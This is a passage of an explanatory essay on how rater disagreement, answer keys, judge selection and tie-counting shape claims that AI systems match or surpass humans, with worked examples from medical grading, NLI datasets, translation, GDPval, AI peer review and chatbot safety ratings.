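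After adjudication, the graders agreed that 210 images showed moderate or worse disease. Working alone, they had caught 74%, 75% and 82% of these cases. Their majority vote caught 88% and missed 25 cases. Adjudication changed the majority's grade on 113 images in total, making it more severe on 97 of them.

A majority-vote key would therefore have counted 25 diseased eyes as less serious than they were. A model that graded them correctly would have been marked wrong on them, so rater variation would have hidden good AI performance. The choice of key also affected how much progress Krause and colleagues measured between an earlier model and their new one. Their score, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen diseased eye above a healthy one, rose from 0.952 to 0.986 with the majority-vote key and from 0.942 to 0.986 with the adjudicated key.

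Against the adjudicated key, the new model caught 97% of the moderate or worse cases, far more than any single specialist. It also raised 123 false alarms, while each specialist raised fewer than 15. On the full five-step scale, its chance-corrected agreement with the key was 0.84, compared with 0.80 to 0.91 for the specialists. The paper reasonably calls the model roughly on par with individual doctors, but it would have looked superhuman if the paper had reported only the share of cases caught.

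Some of the original disagreements were oversights. When a second group of three eye doctors graded the same images, their majority grade differed from the consensus on 193 of them, most commonly because they had missed tiny bulges in the blood vessels (69 cases). Other disagreements came from vague definitions, such as how many haemorrhages make a case severe. The specialists settled these by agreeing on more precise rules than the official scale contains, and another panel might have settled them differently. They also said they had worked more precisely than in everyday practice, so the answer key is an unusually strict standard for judging individual doctors.

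Vague instructions are easier to study in text. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies, serving as the human annotators themselves. When they judged whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics, their chance-corrected agreement was at first only about 0.27. It rose to 0.64 after they rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases.

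The human annotators classified the same texts both times, so familiarity may explain part of the improvement. But it cannot explain why most of the recent AI models also agreed more with the annotators under the new instructions. Two small, older models did worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were harder for them to follow.

If an item is still ambiguous after rewriting, Nakamura and colleagues propose counting it both ways. If 30 of 100 texts clearly belong to a category and another 10 could go either way, the share in the category is between 30% and 40%. Test scores could be reported the same way. If a model got 54 of 60 clear items right and another 40 items were in dispute, its score would be between 54% and 94%. That range is too wide to be much use, but reporting a single score would make the test seem more conclusive than it is.

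Some disagreement remains even when raters are careful and the wording is clear. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) studied tasks in which people judge from one sentence whether a second is true. They took 500 sentence pairs from five existing datasets and showed each to 50 crowd workers, who answered on a sliding scale from "definitely not true" to "definitely true".

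If the disagreement were only noise, the answers to each pair should cluster around one point. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten answers and fitted two statistical models to the rest, one with a single cluster and one that allowed several. A single cluster was enough for most pairs, but about 20% had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the weight. For these pairs, allowing extra clusters generally improved predictions of the ten held-out answers, so the second cluster was not just an accident of which answers were used to fit the model. In one case, people disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

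In a separate experiment, people disagreed more when they had more context. They judged pairs of single words, then the same words in sentences, then with a paragraph of background. The variance of their answers rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Tiredness may explain some of the increase, but tiredness alone would scatter the answers rather than split them into distinct groups, and the split was clearer with sentences and paragraphs than with single words.

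The new answers also show how much a score can depend on who labeled the data. The new majority answer matched the original label on 79% of pairs from the SNLI dataset. BERT, a 2018 language model, scored 89% against the old labels and 83% against the new ones. On another dataset, MNLI, the old and new labels matched on 71% of pairs, and BERT's score fell from 82% to 69%. Part of the mismatch may come from converting slider positions into three categories. Still, replacing one defensible set of labels with another lowered BERT's score by 6 to 13 points, which is more than many of the leads behind claims of superhuman performance.

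### Is agreement between people a ceiling for AI?

Researchers have often assumed that if people agree with each other on only 80% of items, no model can do better than 80%. If that were true, a model that matched inter-rater agreement would have solved the task as well as anyone could.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used simulations to test the assumption that agreement between annotators limits model performance, in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Two simulated annotators sorted items into two classes. For each item, both chose at random with the same probabilities, so they often disagreed on borderline items. The researchers trained a simple model on 1,000 of these labels and tested it on 100 new items. Over 100 runs, the average F1 score was 0.58 between the two annotators and 0.67 between the model and the annotators. The model scored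 higher because it had learned the annotators' shared tendency and applied it without their random variation.

The model also did well when one annotator was systematically stricter than the other, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than they were to one another. It beat inter-rater agreement in 46 of 54 combinations of settings. It fell short only when the annotators used information that the model lacked, and in seven of those eight cases its answers were also partly random. Richie and colleagues also cite 20 real systems that had already exceeded inter-rater agreement, the supposed ceiling.

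The simulations show that inter-rater agreement is not a strict ceiling on model scores, though low agreement is still a useful warning because models tend to score lower where people agree less. The significance of a model exceeding inter-rater agreement depends on whom the model agrees with. Suppose annotators are each right 80% of the time on two-answer items and make mistakes independently. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that is also right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, will also agree with any one annotator 68% of the time.

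Researchers usually score a model against the majority vote of several annotators. If five annotators and a model answer yes-or-no questions independently, each with 80% accuracy, the annotators' majority vote is right 94% of the time. The model agrees with that vote on 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.06, or about 76% of items, while any two annotators agree with each other on 68%. Someone who compares these two percentages will conclude that the model is superhuman, although it is exactly as accurate as each annotator.

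A model can also exceed the rate at which experts agree by learning one team's habits. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) describes models that classify recordings of the brain's electrical activity as normal or abnormal. Previous studies had found that experts agree on 82% to 88% of such recordings. This range did not limit the models on the TUAB dataset, because a single team had labelled it and a model could learn to reproduce that team's judgement, which an expert trained elsewhere would not have had the chance to do.

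### Estimating accuracy without a perfect key

If every annotator makes mistakes, it seems impossible to show that a model is more accurate than they are. Xu, Walder and Xu (2023), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, argue that it can be done without knowing the right answers, by using two limits:

average human accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between annotators)

model accuracy ≥ the model's agreement with the majority vote

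If the second figure is higher than the first, the model must be more accurate than the average annotator.

The human limit assumes that when one annotator is right on an item, another is at least as likely to be right as usual. The chance that both are right is then at least the product of their accuracies. Annotators who are both right also agree, so their rate of agreement is at least that product too. The limit is the square root of the average agreement across all pairs. For instance, annotators who agree 81% of the time can be at most 90% accurate on average.

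The model limit assumes that when the majority vote is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one. On those questions, the model is therefore right at least as often as it agrees with the vote. On all other questions, agreeing with the vote is the same as being right. So the model's score against the majority vote cannot exceed its true accuracy.

Xu and colleagues applied this to language models from 2018 to 2020, all now obsolete. On SNLI, which has 10,000 test items with five annotators each, the human limit was 90.4%, and the best model they considered matched the majority vote on 91.9%. On a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative, the human limit was 96.0% and the best model scored 97.1%. When the task was to sort the same reviews into five grades, the best model scored 59.1%, against a human limit of 79.0%.

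Xu and colleagues also calculated how confident one can be in these verdicts, and the result depends heavily on whether the average in the formula includes each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves. Including these self-comparisons gives a limit of 90.4% on SNLI, and leaving them out gives 87.9%. Xu and colleagues used the lower figure and reached a confidence of 99.99%, but the same calculation with the higher figure gives only about 70%. Only the higher figure is guaranteed to be a limit. If one annotator is always right and another is right half the time, they agree on 50% of items. Without self-comparisons, the formula gives a limit of 71%, the square root of 0.5, but their average accuracy is 75%.

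The assumption about the model is a bigger problem. In the ten-item example, two people agree 75% of the time, so the human limit is about 87%, and the majority-following model passes with a score of 100%. But if the majority is wrong on even one item, the model gets that item wrong every time, which violates the assumption. Any model that has learned people's shared mistakes from their labels has the same fault to some degree.

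Xu and colleagues tested both assumptions on two tasks with known right answers, naming the most common colour in each of 100 images and the most common shape in each of another 100. Both assumptions held. However, unlike the SNLI models, which learned from human labels, the models in these tests learned from computer-generated images, so they had no human mistakes to copy. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting some known right answers before relying on the method, and this check is essential for models trained on human labels. The method also assumes that a right answer exists, so it cannot help with sentence pairs on which groups of people persistently disagree.

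### Comparing the model with one person at a time

The simplest alternative to treating the majority vote as the truth is a leave-one-out comparison. Researchers set one annotator aside, score both that person and the model against the remaining annotators, repeat this for each annotator, and average the results.

Excluding a person's own answers from the answer key used to score them matters because those answers inflate their agreement with the key. On an item where people split 60–40, a member of a three-person panel matches the panel's majority 76% of the time, but an outsider matches it only 53% of the time.

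If the remaining annotators vote on the right answer, the model still gains by following the majority. Comparing answers with one person's at a time reduces this advantage. In the ten-item example, the majority-following model matches a randomly chosen person on 81% of items and a second person matches that person on 75%, so the model's lead falls from 19 points to 6.

Nakamura and colleagues used this approach to find out where models and people disagree. They had 13 AI models and three human annotators classify 100 texts from each of the 14 studies. For each text, they set one annotator aside and called the text clear if the other two agreed, and ambiguous if they didn't. In the seven studies where people agreed most, the models matched the annotator set aside on 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. In the other seven, they matched on 81% of clear texts and 65% of ambiguous ones.

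These averages, combined with the published rates of agreement between the three people, imply that roughly 60% of the models' disagreements with people in the first group fell on the fifth of texts that the three had disagreed about. In the second group, such texts made up just over a third of the total and accounted for about 70% of the disagreements. The models also disagreed more with one another on those texts. So when a model's answer differs from the key, the text is often one that people disagree about too, and counting every such case as a model error makes the model look worse than it is.

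Nakamura and colleagues go further and argue that recent models are as good at this work as attentive people, but the evidence is uneven. In the studies with higher agreement, chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.61 between people and 0.47 to 0.64 between people and each model except the oldest. Most of the other seven studies are a poor test. In one, on emotive rhetoric, the three people agreed no more often than chance, so matching them took no skill. The three had also received no training and had not discussed practice cases, which annotation teams normally do. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the models with trained experts.

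### How many raters a model is worth

Survey equivalence, a method that Paul Resnick and colleagues proposed in 2021, expresses a model's performance as a number of human raters. Researchers measure how well one rater's answer predicts a new rater's answer, then repeat this with the combined answers of two, three or more raters. The model's survey equivalence is the number of raters whose combined answer predicts the new rater's answer as well as the model does.

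In the ten-item example, with majority voting, panels of different sizes would do as follows:

| Raters in the panel | Share of a new person's answers that the panel matches |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75.1% |
| 3 | 77.8% |
| 5 | 78.4% |
| 9 | 78.9% |
| 25 | 79.8% |
| Unlimited | 81.0% |

A model that matches 78.4% of a new person's answers does as well as five raters combined. This comparison is easier to interpret than a raw score because it accounts for the fact that nobody could match more than 81%. It also shows that the majority-following model's perfect score meant little, since an unlimited number of raters combined would match a new person's answers only six percentage points more often than a single rater would.

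The weakness is that the curve soon flattens. A model that scores 78.9% is equivalent to nine raters, and one that scores 79.8% is equivalent to 25, but a test of a few hundred items is too small to distinguish those scores reliably. Equivalence to 25 raters also means only that the model predicts people's answers as well as 25 of them would. If most people share a misconception, a large panel will consistently repeat it.

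### The alternative annotator test

Researchers who want to use a model in place of human annotators face a narrower question, whether it would do the job about as well as one of them. Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test for this purpose in 2025. It needs at least three annotators who have labelled the same items, and it works as follows:

1. Set one annotator aside.
2. On each item, check whether the model or that annotator agrees better with the remaining annotators. A tie counts as a success for both.
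3. Calculate each side's success rate over all the items.
4. Test whether the model's rate is higher than the annotator's rate minus an allowance, which reflects the money and time that the model saves.
5. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

The suggested allowance is 20 percentage points when the annotators are experts, whose time is expensive, and 10 when they are crowd workers. Suppose we set one expert aside and compare the model with that expert on 1,000 items. The model agrees better with the other experts on 100 items, the set-aside expert does on 250, and they tie on 650. Ties count as successes for both, so the model's success rate is 75% and the expert's is 90%. With this many items, the 15-point gap is statistically significantly smaller than 20 points, so the model succeeds against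 this expert. It would fail if the allowance were 10 points.

A model can therefore pass the test while being clearly worse than the people it replaces. That may be a sensible trade-off for a researcher with 100,000 texts to label, but it doesn't justify calling the model human-level. The test also rewards agreement with the other annotators, so a model that follows the majority has the same advantage as before.

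### Scoring against the full spread of answers

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski propose giving up the single answer altogether. Researchers would ask many people about each item and record the share who chose each answer. The model would give a probability for each answer instead of picking one, and its score would depend on how closely its probabilities matched the shares. A common measure of this is cross-entropy:

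cross-entropy = −Σ q ln(p)

For each possible answer, q is the share of people who chose it and p is the probability the model gives it. Lower scores are better, and a model gets the best possible score when p equals q for every answer.

The table applies this to the ten-item example. One model assigns 99% probability to the majority answer on every item, while the other assigns it 95% on the clear items and 60% on the contested ones.

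| | Score on majority key | Cross-entropy, clear items | Cross-entropy, contested items | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 99% sure | 100% | 0.24 | 1.85 | 0.88 |
| Matches the spread | 100% | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.39 |

The two models score the same against the majority key, but cross-entropy shows that the first is badly overconfident on items where people disagree. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found a similar fault in BERT. Even on pairs where its preferred answer matched the majority's, its probabilities were far from the distribution of human answers. The mismatch averaged 0.37, compared with the 0.03 expected from chance variation alone.

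This kind of scoring needs many raters. On an item where people split 60–40, the measured share has a standard error of about 15 percentage points with ten raters and about 7 with 50. The spread of answers also depends on who the raters are, in this case crowd workers from five English-speaking countries. It mixes real differences of view with mistakes, so a model can score higher by predicting how often people make mistakes. It is therefore best to remove mistakes before scoring, through adjudication or clearer instructions.

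A perfect score would also show that the model predicts how people answer, including how their answers split, which is closer to what Ying and colleagues call human-like than to superhuman accuracy. A model can do no better than match the spread of human answers, so this measure cannot support a claim that AI has surpassed people.

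## How the choice of judges changes who wins

A translation, a short story or a sales presentation has no answer key, so researchers ask people to judge its quality. In a blind pairwise comparison, a judge sees two outputs for the same task, one from a person and one from an AI system, and picks the better one without knowing which is which. The AI's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins.

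A win rate near 50% looks like equal quality, but judges who cannot tell good work from bad will produce it too. Suppose judges notice the real difference in quality in a share d of the pairs and guess on the rest. If the AI's output is really better on a share q of the tasks, then

AI's win rate = d × q + (1 − d) / 2

If two judges notice differences independently, they will agree on (1 + d²) / 2 of the pairs.

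| Judges notice the difference in | AI is really better on | AI's win rate | Two judges agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of pairs | 50% of tasks | 50% | 82% |
| 80% of pairs | 20% of tasks | 26% | 82% |
| 10% of pairs | 20% of tasks | 47% | 50.5% |

In the last row, the AI is worse on four tasks out of five, yet its win rate is only three points below parity. The judges agree barely more often than they would by chance. They may be poor judges, but the outputs might also be equally good, or the judges might have different tastes. Researchers can test the judges by including some pairs in which one output has known errors.

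### Machine translation in 2018

In March 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese to English. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of machine and human translations. Bilingual crowd workers scored the translations one sentence at a time. Under this definition, careless judging makes parity easier to reach, because noise in the scores can hide a real difference.

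Later that year, Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk had professional translators compare Microsoft's translations with human ones. The translators saw either single sentences or whole documents. They judged adequacy (whether the translation keeps the meaning) and fluency (whether it reads like good English).

| What the translators judged | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
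| Adequacy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Adequacy, whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole documents | 22% | 29% | 50% |

Professional raters did not overturn the result when they judged the adequacy of single sentences, where the machine's lead was too small to be statistically significant, but they did when they judged whole documents. A system can translate a company's name one way in the first paragraph and another way in the third, which makes the article confusing even if each sentence is acceptable on its own.

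Antonio Toral and colleagues re-examined the same claim and found that professional translators agreed with one another more than non-experts did, and were better at telling human translations from the machine's. The test material also affected the result, because about half of the "Chinese" news had originally been written in English and translated into Chinese. On the articles first written in Chinese, the human translations were better than the machine's.

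Microsoft's finding still held for crowd workers' scores of isolated sentences, which its researchers had measured. But most people who read that a machine had matched human translators would have imagined it translating whole texts, as translators do. The systems of 2018 are obsolete, so these results don't show how today's systems compare with people.

### Judges who recognise AI text

A comparison is blind only if the judges cannot recognise the AI's work. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested whether nine people could recognise AI writing. They took articles from American newspapers and magazines, had AI models write articles with the same titles, and asked the nine to label each one as human or AI. Five often used AI for writing or editing, and the other four used it only for other things or not at all.

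On the first 60 articles, half of which were AI-generated, the four raters who were not frequent users caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones. That is close to guessing, although they rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5. The frequent users caught 93% and wrongly flagged about 4%. They then read 240 more articles, some of them paraphrased or written to sound more human, and their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300.

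Individual frequent users were less dependable. One detected 17% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, and none of those it had written to sound human, because they took informal language as a sign of a human author. The group was also very small and the AI models date from 2024, so the exact percentages will not apply to new models. But the gap between the two groups is far too large to be due to chance.

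Judges who recognise AI text can change its win rate even when it is as good as the human version. Suppose judges choose the human version 60% of the time when they recognise the AI text, because they dislike AI, and 50% of the time when they don't. If they recognise it in 90% of pairs, the AI's win rate is 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 50%, or 41%, compared with 50% from judges who never recognise it. Leaving frequent AI users off the panel would solve that problem, but the panel would then be worse at spotting bad writing. Russell and colleagues found that frequent users noticed overused words, formulaic sentences and vaguely optimistic conclusions, which many editors would call real faults.

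### Trained writers and general readers

Whether AI prose beats human prose can depend on who judges it. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared three AI models from 2024 with writers trained in leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes. Both wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of award-winning authors. The judges were 28 MFA-trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers recruited online. For each pair of AI and human excerpts, they chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style.

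In one condition, the researchers gave the models a prompt with instructions and examples. In the other, they first fine-tuned ChatGPT, training it further on the complete works of the author it was to imitate. The percentages below are calculated from the published odds ratios.

| AI condition and question | MFA readers who chose the AI | General readers who chose the AI | Kappa, MFA readers | Kappa, general readers |
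|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, quality | 27% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Prompted, style | 29% | 51% | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 58% | 70% | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned, style | 74% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.26 |

The odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were. For MFA readers judging the quality of prompted AI text, the ratio was 0.13, and the paper describes ratios of this size as six- to eight-fold preferences for human writing. The ratio is the odds that readers chose the AI excerpt divided by the odds that they chose the human one. If a share p of choices were for the AI excerpt, the ratio equals (p / (1 − p))², the square of the ordinary odds. A ratio of 0.13 therefore means that about 27% of choices were for the AI excerpt, or fewer than three votes for the human excerpt per vote for the AI one. The same conversion gives the percentages that the paper reports for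 the fine-tuned model.

On the quality of prompted text, the AI won among general readers but clearly lost among the other group. Whoever chose a mixed panel could make either side win by changing the mix. The AI would win more than 50% of the judgements once general readers supplied about three quarters of them.

General readers hardly agreed with one another; their kappas (agreement corrected for chance) were about 0.1. A lead of 57% to 43% over thousands of judgements is very unlikely to be luck, so they were not simply guessing. Chakrabarty and colleagues plausibly attribute the low agreement to diverse tastes, but some people clicking through without reading would also lower it.

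The MFA readers were not neutral judges either. They had written the human excerpts, and although none judged their own work, they were judging people with the same training. They may also have recognised the AI's writing. An AI-text detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, and MFA readers were least likely to choose the excerpts it scored as most AI-like. Measurable features of style, mainly clichés, accounted for only about 16% of that effect.

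After fine-tuning, the two groups of judges no longer disagreed about who won. Both preferred the AI on both questions, and the detector flagged only 3% of the AI excerpts. The claim that a fine-tuned model beat trained writers therefore holds with either set of judges for short imitations of a known author. It does not extend to whole novels, because the study did not include any.

### GDPval: professionals judging professional work

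OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applies pairwise comparison to office work such as legal briefs, care plans and spreadsheets. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which cover 44 occupations. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared the AI's work with a human expert's, spending more than an hour on each comparison on average. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons.

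To measure how far judges agreed, the researchers gave each verdict a number H, which was 1 if the judge preferred the AI, 0 if the judge preferred the human and 0.5 for a tie. For two judges of the same output,

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

A judge who calls a tie therefore half agrees with one who picks a winner. Average agreement was 71%.

How good 71% agreement is depends on the model being tested. GPT-4o, the weakest, had a win rate of 12.5%. Two judges who picked it at random at that rate, with no ties, would agree on 0.125² + 0.875², or 78%, of comparisons. For GPT-5, with a win rate of 39%, they would agree on 52%. The 71% is an average over strong and weak models. Patwardhan and colleagues report that agreement was highest for the weak models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's, so it must have been below average on the close contests that decide whether an AI has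 reached parity. They did not correct for chance agreement, arguing that the usual statistics suit ordered verdicts less well, though weighted versions of kappa exist for such scales.

Second opinions show more directly that the choice of judges can change who wins. When other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred GPT-5's work in 23% of their ratings. It would be a mistake to add these reversals to its score, because nobody reviewed its wins in the same way. GPT-5 lost 61% of comparisons, so reversing 23% of those losses would add 14 points to its score. If the new experts had also reversed 36% of its wins, that gain would have been canceled and its score would have stayed at 39%.

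Ties have a large effect on the headline figure. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives three versions of the score, from which the shares of ties and human wins follow by subtraction:

| Model | AI wins or ties | AI wins | Ties | Human wins | AI wins, no ties allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 35.5% | 3.3% | 61.2% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% | 49.8% | 21.1% | 29.1% | 61.0% |
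| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 60.0% | 14.1% | 25.9% | 67.6% |

OpenAI's headline figure of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking counts every tie as a win for the model. If ties count as wins for the professionals instead, they score 50.2%. Because 21.1% of comparisons were ties, two evenly matched sides would each score 60.6% on this measure. GPT-5.2 Thinking was still ahead, since it won 49.8% of comparisons outright and lost 29.1%. How ties are counted matters more when comparing the two versions of GPT-5.2. Pro leads Thinking by 3 points if ties count as wins and by 10 if they don't.

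The scores have since risen further. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported GDPval wins or ties of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The professionals beat GPT-5.5 in the other 15.1% of its comparisons. They would have matched its outright wins only if about 70% of comparisons were ties, so its lead does not depend on how ties are counted. OpenAI did not include GDPval in its results tables for GPT-6 Astra in September.

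It is less clear what the judges were rewarding. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1's win rate was 46% on PDFs and 48% on slides but only 14% on plain text, and suggests that attractive layout swayed the judges. The judges' written reasons fit this explanation, praising Claude mostly for its appearance and GPT-5 for its accuracy. However, the plain-text tasks also come from different occupations, so Claude may have been worse at that work. Layout is also part of the job when a client has asked for slides.

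The test was also not fully blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the writing style, and they acknowledge that judges could have guessed the model from it. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes identified itself by name.

### Scientists judging peer reviews

Peer reviewers are scientists who criticise a paper before a journal publishes it. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The journals' own reviewers wrote some of the reviews, and three AI models wrote the others. The researchers split the reviews into 2,960 points. For each point, a scientist decided whether it was correct, then whether it was significant, then whether the reviewer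 had backed it with enough evidence.

The scientists also named the best human reviewer of each paper. The table compares that person with GPT-5.2, the strongest of the three models.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | Best human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Points judged correct | 86.2% | 92.3% |
| Average significance of correct points, from 0 to 2 | 1.61 | 1.39 |
| Points that were correct, significant and well supported | 60.0% | 48.2% |
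| Number of such verdicts in the whole study | 259 | 544 |

A higher share of GPT-5.2's points were fully useful, but the human made more fully useful points in total. The study's rules help explain both results. The AI could make at most five points and was told to raise only major issues, while human reviewers had no limit and often listed typos too. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they said that GPT-5.2 matched or exceeded the best human in 48.6% of cases. That figure includes ties, so they preferred the human's review slightly more than half the time. These comparisons were not blind, because the scientists' forms labelled the AI reviews.

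Twenty-seven of the papers had two scientists each, who agreed 84.7% of the time on whether the human reviewers' points were correct. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.12, conventionally labeled "slight" agreement. Gwet's AC1, which also corrects for chance, was 0.81, or "almost perfect" on the same scale.

The measures diverge because the scientists marked nearly everything correct. Kim and colleagues do not print the full counts for the 568 points, but these reproduce all three figures:

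| | Second scientist: correct | Second scientist: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scientist: correct | 470 | 44 | 514 |
| First scientist: incorrect | 43 | 11 | 54 |
| Total | 513 | 55 | 568 |

Each scientist marks about 90% of points as correct, so they would agree 83% of the time by chance. They actually agree 84.7% of the time, which is hardly any better, so kappa is close to zero.

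The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 to avoid this result. He assumed that judges guess only on the items that are hard to classify, and that when nearly all items get the same verdict, few of them can be hard. With two possible verdicts, chance agreement is then

P_e = 2π(1 − π)

Here π is the average share of items that the judges put in one of the two categories. When π is 0.904, P_e is only 0.17, and AC1 = (0.847 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.17), or about 0.81.

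Kim and colleagues use AC1 as their main measure because kappa is known to give odd results on such lopsided data. But AC1 gives odd results too. A judge who marked every point correct without reading any would have a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.89, which is higher than the AC1 for two real scientists.

AC1 is a fair guide to whether two scientists will usually give the same verdict, but kappa is more informative for finding out which points are wrong. Of the 98 points in the table that at least one scientist marked incorrect, both marked only 11 incorrect. Most verdicts that a human reviewer had made a mistake were therefore one scientist's opinion. Such disagreements partly cancel out over hundreds of points, so the human lead on correctness may well be real. But GPT-5.2's lead depends on significance, where the scientists agreed least, choosing the same one of three levels for 60% of points.

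The researchers also had AI models repeat the scientists' assessments, and report that the models came close to the level of agreement between two people. The same arithmetic weakens this claim. On correctness, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists 87.9% of the time, while the scientists agreed with each other 85.8% of the time. But across human and AI points together, a judge who marked every point correct would have agreed with the scientists about 89% of the time.

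### Experts or intended users

The best argument for expert judges is that users often cannot check the output themselves. Someone who cannot read Chinese will not notice when a fluent translation from it has the wrong meaning. In the peer-review study, Claude Opus 4.5 complained that a paper on air pollution had not corrected for a known bias in climate models. The objection sounded serious, but the scientist who assessed it pointed to the equation and lines where the paper made that correction. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The criticism was accurate, but a physicist explained that teams at the CERN laboratory normally keep such material internal. A judge from another field could easily have given the models credit for both points.

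Those who favour intended users as judges reply that much work is meant to please or help its recipients, and that experts can share tastes nobody else has. MFA readers may agree with one another because they see real differences in quality, or because their programmes taught them to like the same things. One reason Chakrabarty and colleagues asked general readers is that, under American copyright law, whether a company may use a book without permission depends partly on the effect on the market for that book. Most book buyers do not have an MFA, so general readers' preferences are more relevant to that effect, even if they agree little with one another.

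Users are better judges than professionals of qualities they experience directly, such as whether a story is enjoyable or an explanation is clear. Their approval is poor evidence that a diagnosis is right or a contract is valid. Many GDPval tasks need judgement from both groups, but GDPval's scores come only from members of the profession. A nurse can tell whether a care plan is medically sound, for example, but the patient has to understand it.

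## When people disagree about what is harmful

Developers also ask people whether an AI system's output is harmful. In a typical safety benchmark, a chatbot responds to prompts designed to elicit harmful output, and several raters label each conversation safe or unsafe. The chatbot's pass rate is the share of conversations that a majority of raters label safe.

When raters disagree about whether a chatbot's response is harmful, a majority vote leaves out the minority's ratings. The pass rate may still be a fair summary if different people are outvoted each time. But if the outvoted raters usually belong to the same group, the chatbot can be much less safe for that group than the pass rate suggests.

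Suppose 15% of the people rating a chatbot's conversations belong to a minority that some of the conversations insult. If 80% of the minority and 20% of the other raters call those conversations unsafe, then 29% of all raters do (0.15 × 80 + 0.85 × 20), so a majority vote labels them safe.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that everyone calls unsafe | 50 | 60 |
| Contested conversations | 150 | 20 |
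| Pass rate by majority vote of all raters | 95% | 94% |
| Pass rate by majority vote of the minority | 80% | 92% |

Chatbot A is slightly safer than B by the overall vote, which fails A on 50 conversations, but the minority would fail it on 200 and would much prefer B. The minority's own vote also hides disagreement, because a fifth of its members saw nothing wrong with the contested conversations. On average, a member of the minority would fail 17% of A's conversations, and someone outside it would fail 8%.

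### DICES: 350 conversations and 123 raters

Real ratings can show such patterns only if many people from each group rate the same conversations. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected such ratings in *DICES Dataset*. The more balanced of their two sets has 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. For this set, the researchers recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers across age and ethnic groups, and every rater judged every conversation. They later excluded 19 raters' work for poor quality, leaving 104 raters in the results.

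Each rater answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. A rater's verdict on a conversation was unsafe if they answered "yes" to any question, and unsure if they answered "unsure" to at least one and "yes" to none. By this rule, just over 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. The rule also magnifies small error rates. A rater who wrongly answered "yes" to a random 2% of questions would rate 28% of harmless conversations unsafe (1 − 0.98¹⁶).

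Trust and safety experts, who write the guidelines that raters normally follow, labelled the same conversations. They disagreed with the crowd's majority vote on 34% of them: 30% were unsafe according to the experts alone, and 4% according to the crowd alone. The chatbot's pass rate is therefore 26 percentage points higher under the crowd's labels than under the experts'. Neither pass rate would describe the chatbot's everyday behaviour, because the researchers deliberately included many conversations with unsafe replies.

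Groups of raters can differ widely on whether the same conversation is safe. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and a chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. A majority of five randomly chosen Black raters would call it unsafe about 84% of the time, compared with about 25% of the time for five White raters. The researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, so the gap is probably wider than usual.

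Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, looked for patterns across all 350 conversations. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works for any number of raters, and with a related measure for pairs of raters from different groups. They then calculated

group association index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

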